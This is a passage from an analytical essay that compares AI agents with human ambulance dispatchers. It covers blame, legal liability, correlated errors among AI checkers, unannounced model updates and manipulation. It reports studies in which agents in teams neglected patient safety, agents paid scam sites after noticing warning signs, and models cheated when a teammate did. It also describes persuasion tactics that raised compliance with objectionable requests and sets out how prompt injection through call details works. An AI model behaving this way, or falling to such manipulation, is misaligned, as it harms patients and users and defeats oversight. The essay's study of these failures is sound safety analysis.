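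One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The president's commission also found systemic problems, but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

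Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell mainly on them and not on the designers, managers and regulators. The Kiro case fits her term less well. Amazon says users can configure which actions Kiro may take, which would give them more control than the operators had over the design of their instruments.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran experiments on how people divide blame between a person and a machine. They described a car with a driver and a monitor, whose job was to correct the driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In some stories the driver was steering correctly, but the monitor wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. In others the driver headed towards a pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much blame each deserved and how far each had caused the death.

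When only the monitor made a mistake, participants blamed the monitor, whether it was a person or a machine. When both agents made mistakes, blame depended on which was a person and which was a machine. The table gives average ratings of blame and causal responsibility combined, from the first study's 786 American participants. The figures come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper.

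| Driver | Monitor | Rating of driver | Rating of monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine received 11 to 15 points less blame when it shared the car with a person than when it shared it with another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. People received about as much blame when they shared the car with a machine as when they shared it with another person.

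The effect was much smaller in some later studies. The gap between people and machines was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 points when the researchers presented the crash as a newspaper article, and only 2.6 points when they repeated this with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The 2.6-point gap was statistically reliable, and 33 of 40 demographic subgroups blamed the person more. But it is weak support for Awad and colleagues' expectation that juries will be biased towards absolving car manufacturers. They acknowledge that their cases were hypothetical, and that people judge real crashes amid news coverage and other people's opinions.

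Being unable to prevent a crash may not excuse a driver much either. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 participants one of five versions of a story in which an automated car suddenly signalled for its driver to take over, the driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash. They still held the driver primarily responsible, and no less so when the driver had only been daydreaming. They also did not shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer. This pattern is close to what Elish describes.

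People are not always lenient towards machines. In the two studies in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even though some of the situations might be harder for a machine and others for a person. Awad and colleagues had found almost equal ratings, about 76, when a person or a machine was driving alone and failed to swerve. The evidence for leniency therefore comes mostly from cases in which a person can share the blame.

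If an ambulance service had an AI agent propose recalls and a person confirm them, a bad recall would be a mistake by both, and the public might blame the person more. This is a guess based on research on cars by Awad and colleagues, who expect similar patterns in other fields but did not test any.

### Who pays

Courts need a defendant who can pay, so the software's legal status has mattered less than one might expect. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission" (Sookman, 2024). It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website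 and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

The tribunal used the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation, which Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* sets out. The airline owed the passenger a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and he relied on it and lost money. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), apparently nobody presented evidence about the chatbot's nature or who had designed it. The passenger got redress without anybody having to explain why the chatbot was wrong. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts.

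California has since ruled out a related defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or arguing that someone else was at fault. If a family sued the vendor of an AI dispatcher, the vendor could argue that the ambulance service had given the agent the wrong permissions.

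The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

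The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings.

These laws and proposals all direct claims to people and companies, not to the AI agent itself. People and companies can pay, and they have a reason to prevent the next claim. A company can also learn from an accident while it disputes the blame. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes two 2016 crashes of automated cars. Google accepted partial responsibility after its car hit a bus, whereas Tesla emphasised its customers' "control and responsibility" after a fatal crash. Both companies promised to update their software.

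### A duty with nobody behind it

The hazard analysis of the dispatch centre might include a rule that the dispatcher must not recall an ambulance from a dying patient unless another can arrive in time. If the dispatcher is a person, the rule has support that the control diagram does not show, because the dispatcher knows that an inquiry may follow a bad recall. They may therefore report a near miss, object to an unsafe procedure, or ring a crew to check before recalling it.

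STPA can represent this support, because it counts management discipline and the courts as forms of control. If an AI agent takes over the dispatcher's job, the arrow from the managers to the dispatcher stays on the diagram, but dismissal no longer works as a means of control. An analyst who doesn't notice this will overestimate how much control the managers have. The agent may also never object to an unsafe procedure unless somebody designs it to.

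Cranefield and Oren describe the RACI matrix, a chart business managers use to separate doing a job from answering for it. It lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several parties may be responsible for the work, but only one person is accountable and has the authority to approve or refuse it. An AI dispatcher could be listed as responsible, but the accountable person would have to be someone at the service who has the power to change the agent's permissions or take it out of use. The service would also need a contract that obliges the vendor to correct the model.

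If the analysis assigns the duty to the AI dispatcher alone, the managers and the vendor may each assume the other is watching for bad recalls. After a death, the agent could produce a complete log and a fluent explanation, and the family could receive compensation. But it might still be dispatching the next night with the same permissions, because nobody had the job of changing them.

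## Do AI agents fail the way people fail?

After a fatal recall, an inquiry has to find out whether the same mistake is about to happen at other desks. That seems much more likely if the mistake was made by an AI agent with copies running at all the desks than if it was made by a tired person who misread a screen. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason.

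The contrast is slightly overstated, because people who have never met also make the same mistakes. Engineers had good evidence of this decades before anybody built a language model.

### What sets off a mistake

A patient whose heart has stopped may keep gasping for minutes, which doctors call agonal breathing. Callers describe it as sighing, gurgling, snorting or "barely breathing", according to *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*. Dispatchers can easily mistake it for a sign of life. The review *Telephone-assisted CPR* estimates that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests, with individual studies ranging from 56% to 97%. In one study it covers, dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in over 92% of cases with no breathing, but in only 23% of cases with agonal breathing.

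Dispatch services know about this problem. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* explains that their protocols list descriptions of breathing that should make a dispatcher suspect cardiac arrest in an unconscious patient.

Language models also fail in ways of their own. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) tested models on telephone triage, where a nurse decides from a brief note whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or rest at home. When simply asked to decide, the models overrated urgency at rates of up to 50%. The rate fell to at most 2% when software made them work through the guidelines that nurses use. The researchers built that software themselves, so others should repeat the test.

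Overrating urgency is not a harmless error for an ambulance service, since an ambulance on its way to a sprained ankle is not free for a cardiac arrest. People do it too. In different studies, between 8% and 45% of dispatchers' resuscitation instructions were for patients whose hearts had not stopped. The direction of the error therefore does not separate people from models, and written guidelines seem to help both. The clearer difference is that years of recorded calls have taught dispatch services where people go wrong, and no such record exists for a model that came out last month. (An attacker can also supply a trigger on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

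### Hard calls and easy calls

Managers usually assume that a dispatcher who coped well with a coach crash can also deal with a sprained ankle. There is little evidence for making the same assumption about AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares agents on easy, medium and hard tasks. Some models were more consistent on hard tasks than on easy ones, probably because they kept failing the hard ones, while others were more consistent on easy tasks. Robustness, meaning how well an agent copes with faults and changes around it, was steadier, and models that were robust on hard tasks tended to be robust on easy ones too.

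An ambulance service might therefore learn from a good result on hard calls how an agent would handle a garbled message, but not whether it would treat the same simple call the same way twice. The cases that the triage models escalated were routine. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which compares several Claude models on small programming jobs, reports similar unevenness. Code for databases and log-ins stayed stable from one model to the next, while the simpler job of putting data into a fixed format did not, and one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The test was small and the researchers checked it by hand, but it is still a reason to try an AI dispatcher on thousands of ordinary calls as well as on simulated disasters.

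### The arithmetic of a second checker

One way to compensate for an unreliable agent is to add another. Suppose two AI agents each read every recall before it goes to the crew, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. Someone who assumes their errors are independent will multiply 5% by 5% and expect both to miss one bad recall in 400.

To see what happens if they are not independent, let X be 1 when the first agent misses a bad recall and 0 when it catches it, and let Y be the same for the second agent. If each agent's miss rate is p, then X and Y both have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their product is 1 only when both agents miss, so its average is the probability of a double miss. By definition, the correlation between X and Y is

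r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p = 5%, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first agent's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 85.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

A double miss is more than ten times as likely at a correlation of r = 0.5 as at r = 0, even though each agent's own miss rate is the same. At r = 1, the second agent is useless as a check because it misses everything the first one misses.

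Analysts of human error have used the same arithmetic for over 40 years. In the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst who thinks one human error makes the next more likely chooses among five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that each level amounts to a weight between 0 and 100%, which is the r in the formula when the two error rates are equal. "High dependence" is a weight of 50%, so two human checkers at that level would also both miss 2.6% of bad recalls.

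The weights never had a documented basis, and the original handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park began to estimate them using students who ran a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, but each was based on only one or two occasions when both actions failed. Analysts have therefore had a sound formula for people but very little idea which weights to use in it.

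### One hundred desks

The same reasoning applies to dispatchers who work separately. Suppose a heatwave brings the same unusual kind of call to 100 desks, and each dispatcher has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. The expected number of errors is five, whether the dispatchers err independently or are all copies of one model.

If the desks are independent, the chance that more than ten get it wrong is only about 1%, and the chance that all 100 do is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10¹³⁰. If the desks are copies that always respond identically, all 100 get it wrong 5% of the time, and none do the rest of the time.

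For anything in between, the variance of the number of errors at n desks is

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r],

where r is the correlation between any two desks. The standard deviation is 2.2 errors at r = 0, 15.5 at r = 0.5 and 21.8 at r = 1. An ambulance service can plan for five errors, because neighbouring areas can lend it vehicles. If all 100 desks have just sent their ambulances to people with mild sunburn, no neighbour has any to lend.

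Real copies would not behave identically. Callers word things differently, and a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently the second time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation from consistent error in small models making rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered around that model's average error for the question, and the scatter was independent, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Averaging many answers would remove the scatter but not the model's average error. If a model tends to underestimate how long a river crossing takes, 100 copies will give 100 slightly different arrival times, nearly all too early.

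### Twenty-seven programmers

An experiment on people first led engineers to doubt that separate checkers are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, and the versions then run side by side and vote. The method is modelled on the use of backup parts in mechanical systems, and it should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the flaps on the Airbus A310.

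*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

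Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was still right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, where Knight and Leveson's statistics imply there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which was unsafe because the arithmetic had limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined early on appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the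 others. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was worthless. Its supporters still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

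In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They kept the specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the million-test campaign, and used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
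| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Joint failures were about ten times as common as independence predicts for the students, and just under four times as common for the agents. But the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. Among the 13 agent programs in Pascal, the students' language, the ratio was 155. The lower overall figure for agents is therefore not enough to conclude that they err more independently than people.

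The agents' failures also matched each other more exactly than the students' did, which may be a more telling difference. When two of the students' programs both left out the 180-degree case, one failed 231 tests and the other only 37, because the rest of their code differed. Ron and colleagues could compare 158 pairs of failing agent programs from different coding tools, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes bigger than necessary.

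Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The improvement came mainly from outvoting the few very bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, each time because a majority of its programs failed together.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

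To avoid using two copies of the same model, a service could buy its second checker from another company. How much this would help depends on r, the correlation between the two models' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With a miss rate of 8%, the formula predicts that two judges would both miss 0.64% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 4.8% of the time at that correlation.

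Choosing models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. Among the six leading models in the study, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. It also hardly changed on that dataset when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which they measured by the errors of weaker models.

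Ten judges built from five smaller, weaker models had a lower average correlation, 0.21, but still provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent judges. This figure is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. The denominator is the bracketed term in the formula for the 100 desks. By the same calculation, 100 desks with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent desks.

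Strong and weak models shared few errors (correlation 0.07), so a weak second checker might catch mistakes that a strong one would repeat, though it would also add its own. On one of Hossain and colleagues' two datasets, a mixed panel of eleven models voted most accurately. On the other, the three leading models alone scored 93.3%, against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found, on a much larger scale, that more accurate models share more errors. It compared 71 models from one leaderboard on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the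 same basic design agreed more, but the link with accuracy held even after allowing for that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

Kim and colleagues' 60% measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it shouldn't be used as r in the formula. Such agreement matters most when a service takes a vote, because wrong answers that differ can't easily win. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

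*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much voting among programs improves correctness, compared with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, that figure was only 24%. Changing the instructions, even to request unconventional solutions, made hardly any difference. Telling one copy of an agent to be the dispatcher and another to be a sceptical reviewer is therefore unlikely to make their failures much more independent.

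*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while the average correlation in a cluster of other models was 0.90. Claude and Gemini were the most faithful models in that comparison, which is the opposite of the pattern in Kim and colleagues' data. The value of r evidently depends on the models and the task, so an ambulance service would have to measure it on its own calls by counting how often both checkers miss the same planted error.

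### People share their mistakes too

Nobody seems to have measured r for two ambulance dispatchers, but the figures on agonal breathing allow a rough estimate. Suppose that 45% of cardiac arrests involve agonal breathing, which is the upper figure in *Telephone-assisted CPR*, and count every case without resuscitation instructions as a miss. Dispatchers then miss 77% of the patients who gasp and 8% of the others, or 39% overall. If two dispatchers who had never met listened to every call, and erred independently within each group of patients, both would miss

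0.45 × 0.77² + 0.55 × 0.08² = 27%

of arrests, where full independence would give 15%. Solving the formula for r gives about 0.5.

This is close to the figure for the leading language models, and it arises without any shared training, only because some calls are much harder than others. Two dispatchers who had taken the same course and read from the same protocol would presumably be even more alike. A fair comparison with copies of an AI agent therefore can't assume r = 0 for people.

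In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) finds that AI models' errors are much more correlated than people's. Three older models forecast 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any false belief. The range for people also comes from other research, which may not have used comparable questions, so the true difference between models and people could be much smaller.

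Spiro also compared the direction and size of people's and models' biases on different topics. For questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it fits Spiro's suggestion that the models learned human biases from human writing. If they did, a person and an AI agent may also fail together.

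Even when the patient was gasping, about one human dispatcher in four gave the right instructions, so a second dispatcher would sometimes have caught the first one's mistake. But a second copy of an AI agent would catch the first copy's mistake only if it gave a different answer, and an agent's answers may vary very little from one attempt to the next.

### Agents that leave it to each other

The formula for two checkers assumes that each is as careful alongside the other as it would be alone. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are often less careful in groups, as when each bystander at an emergency expects someone else to act. They call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found something very similar in teams of AI agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

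In the main experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight others, all running on the same model.

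With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. This pattern did not hold in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

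Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all of these less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, a single agent's safety score was 0.241 higher than a team's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among runs that were alike on all three behaviours, the difference shrank to 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They explained much less of the gap in the news task, where the link was consistent for only one model.

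The remedies also resemble those used in human organisations. The best results came from giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any agent's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped.

The agents' behavior resembled people's, but the reason for it may be different. A bystander may do nothing for fear of looking foolish. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one module may leave the others alone. They tested only Claude models, so agents from other companies might behave differently.

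For the two agents that check recalls, the finding means that each agent's miss rate, p, may rise when the second agent is added. If, for example, p doubled from 5% to 10% because each agent left some of the checking to the other, then at r = 0.5 both would miss 5.5% of bad recalls. That is more than the 5% a single agent would miss if it knew it was alone.

### Changes nobody announced

Managers can usually predict how people's reliability will change. Dispatchers tire towards the end of a shift and improve over the years. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but its vendor can change it between one call and the next.

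In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without matching public disclosure. A vendor can make such a change without altering the model's weights, for example by rewriting its own standing instructions, adjusting a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model. They examined nine companies that sell access to their models, and none published enough for an outsider to check that the model now answering is the one described in the company's safety documents.

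Part of the problem is that a model's name may not identify its version. A service can often choose between a dated version of a model and a general name that always points to the latest one. All nine companies offered versioned names, but only two published which version each general name currently stood for. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the company has replaced the model behind it several times.

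*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed.

Small differences are harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of a silent change. It might equally have been chance. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two older models the same questions again, with no update in between, the models' answers changed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

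An ambulance service could allow for this with a measure from *RADE* (2026), which is the probability that two versions of a system treat the same request differently:

D = P(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome).

The service could run 10,000 recorded calls through the agent before and after an update. It would also need to run them through the old version a second time, to measure how often the agent's decisions change without an update. If the update changed the decision on 600 calls and a simple repeat changed it on 300, somebody should read the 600. D counts every change alike, so some of the new decisions may be improvements. It also misses changes that leave the type of decision the same, such as still sending an ambulance but with the wrong directions.

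The service can only do this if it knows that the model has been updated. If it requests the model by a general name instead of a dated version, a new version may reach all 100 desks before anyone has tested it. Suppose each desk takes ten calls an hour and the staff need six hours to notice a new fault. By then the faulty version has handled 6,000 calls. If the service had kept the dated version and tried the new one at five desks first, the faulty version would have handled 300.

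Bad practice can also spread quickly among people, for instance when a manager sends every dispatcher a mistaken procedure at the start of a shift. But some dispatchers will remember the old procedure, and one may ask the manager whether the new one is right. An updated AI agent has no memory of how it worked before unless someone has built one in.

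## Can AI agents be misled and misused the way people can?

An ambulance may also go to the wrong place because somebody wants it to. A caller might want a crew out of the way, or a manager might want figures that make the service look better than it is. Someone can get a dispatcher to act against the purpose of the job in four ways, and the comparison between people and AI agents is different for each.

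| Method | What the manipulator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A believable story | A caller invents a heart attack to keep an ambulance busy |
| Injection | A way to put text in front of the dispatcher | A caller words the call details so that the dispatcher takes them as an instruction |
| Wrongful order | Authority over the dispatcher | A manager tells the dispatcher to record late arrivals as on time |
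| Alteration | Control of the dispatcher's instructions, weights or permissions | Somebody deletes the rule against recalling an ambulance from a dying patient |

### False information

A dispatcher can't see the patient and usually has to take the caller's word, so a good liar can deceive a human or AI dispatcher. People are poor at detecting lies in conversation. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players questioned AI agents to work out which one was lying. They were right in 235 of 415 sessions (57%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Players who used all eight questions did no better than those who used fewer.

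Some of the newest evidence that AI agents can be misled comes from *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and sent agents to run ordinary errands on them. Every site displayed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over a password. One site, for example, asked for a $150 deposit to be sent to a private owner and stated that it would not count towards the rental. Agents built on six recent models took the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites.

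The same models recognised 88% to 100% of the scams when the researchers instead asked them whether a site was legitimate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worst on the errands, at 35%, but recognised 98% of the scams when asked. Some agents remarked on a suspicious condition and then accepted it anyway, at times because they took the user's request as permission to agree to whatever the site required. An AI dispatcher might likewise recognise a hoax call when asked whether it was one, but still send an ambulance if the same call came in as ordinary work.

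People fall for these sites too. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that online fraud cost its victims $442 billion in one year. But they compared the models only with one another, so their results don't show whether a person or an AI agent is easier to cheat.

### People and agents on the same websites

Other researchers have compared agents and people directly using "dark patterns", web designs that steer users into choices they did not mean to make, such as a pre-ticked box for extra insurance. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents and 200 people on 700 tasks, each with one dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to 55 live websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Most of the people did not realise that the researchers had added the patterns.

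| Study and websites | People steered | Agents steered |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, sites built for the test | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, saved copies of real sites | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, live sites with added patterns | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |

The figures for humans are almost the same in the two studies, but those for agents differ by a factor of about two, even though both studies included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt their generated tasks and used the results to make the traps harder, which may have favoured traps that work on agents. This can't fully explain the gap, because their agents also did badly on the real sites.

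The results seem to depend heavily on the design of the test. In Cuvin and colleagues' test, false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, steered GPT-5 on 89% of the relevant tasks and people on 18%. In Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and the people both avoided such signs more than 90% of the time. An ambulance service therefore couldn't assume that its own dispatchers would be fooled at the overall rate found in either study.

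Cuvin and colleagues also report that larger models were easier to steer, with the rate rising from 38.5% for the smallest version of one model to 73.7% for the largest. Part of the rise may be because the smallest version completed only 12% of its tasks and may often have got lost before it reached the trap. But extra reasoning did harm in at least one case. An agent shopping for an air fryer closed a pop-up that urged it to buy a particular one before stocks ran out. With a small allowance for reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With a large allowance, it later recalled the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought the one advertised.

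Guo and colleagues found that an agent's weaknesses depended partly on how it received the web page. Agents that worked only from screenshots often missed a faint "close" button and avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people. Agents that also read the page's code avoided at least 93%. With advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, the screenshot agents did best, apparently because the other agents' software marked out the button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. Similarly, a dispatcher who hears the caller might notice a laugh in the background, while one that reads a transcript might notice that the address doesn't exist.

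People and agents may also fall for the same trick for different reasons. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, watched 22 people and six agents deal with 16 dark patterns. The people tended to skim the page and follow habits from other websites, while the agents concentrated on finishing the task, even when they had noticed something wrong. When a site slipped an extra item into the shopping basket, 70% of the people corrected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate but went on to the checkout. Two agents built to operate computers were more careful and checked with the user before some sensitive steps.

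Better screen design might help a person who skims, but it would do little for an agent that has already seen the problem and needs a rule about when to stop.

### Persuasion without lies

A caller can also put pressure on a dispatcher without saying anything false. Psychologists have studied many techniques for this, and some work on language models. Til Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites Meincke and colleagues' study of 126,000 conversations, in which seven classic principles of persuasion raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

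Jordan tested the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which somebody makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment on people, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%, although later reviews found that the effect is usually small. Jordan's smaller request was for an opinion that models often decline to give, such as which institution of a certain type deserves a particular criticism. The larger request was to rank all such institutions, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

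| Model | Agreed when asked directly | Agreed after refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four of the five Anthropic models but backfired on the fifth and on the leading models from OpenAI and Google. It can also backfire on people if the first request is outrageous enough. Jordan found no significant gain for any model on requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. An ambulance is also something usable, so demanding three ambulances and then settling for one might not help a caller.

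Colleagues' behaviour influences people and some AI models. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of cases when another agent on its team set an honest example and in 98% when that agent set a bad one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, without reading its teammate's message. An ambulance service would have to test its own model, because only some models respond to their peers as people do.

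### Instructions in the wrong place

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives the service's standing instructions and the caller's words as one sequence of text. If we split the context into the instructions, s, and the call details, d, the probability of a command a becomes P(a | s, d; w), where w is the weights, as before. The call details are supposed to affect the command only as information about the patient.

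Suppose d′ is the same call with one more sentence, which demands some command a* but adds no information about any patient or ambulance. A dispatcher that was immune to injection would satisfy

P(a* | s, d′; w) ≤ P(a* | s, d; w)

for every such sentence. In words, the demand would never make the command more likely, though it might reasonably make the dispatcher suspicious. Developers train models to come closer to this, but the training produces a tendency and not a guarantee.

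A human dispatcher who found "recall Ambulance 4" in the address field would probably think it was a mistake. To get the dispatcher to obey, the caller would have to pose as someone entitled to give the order, such as a hospital manager, which would be ordinary deception about who is speaking. Some prompt injections also rely on impersonation, by imitating messages from the agent's user. Others, such as text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, have no equivalent in fraud against people.

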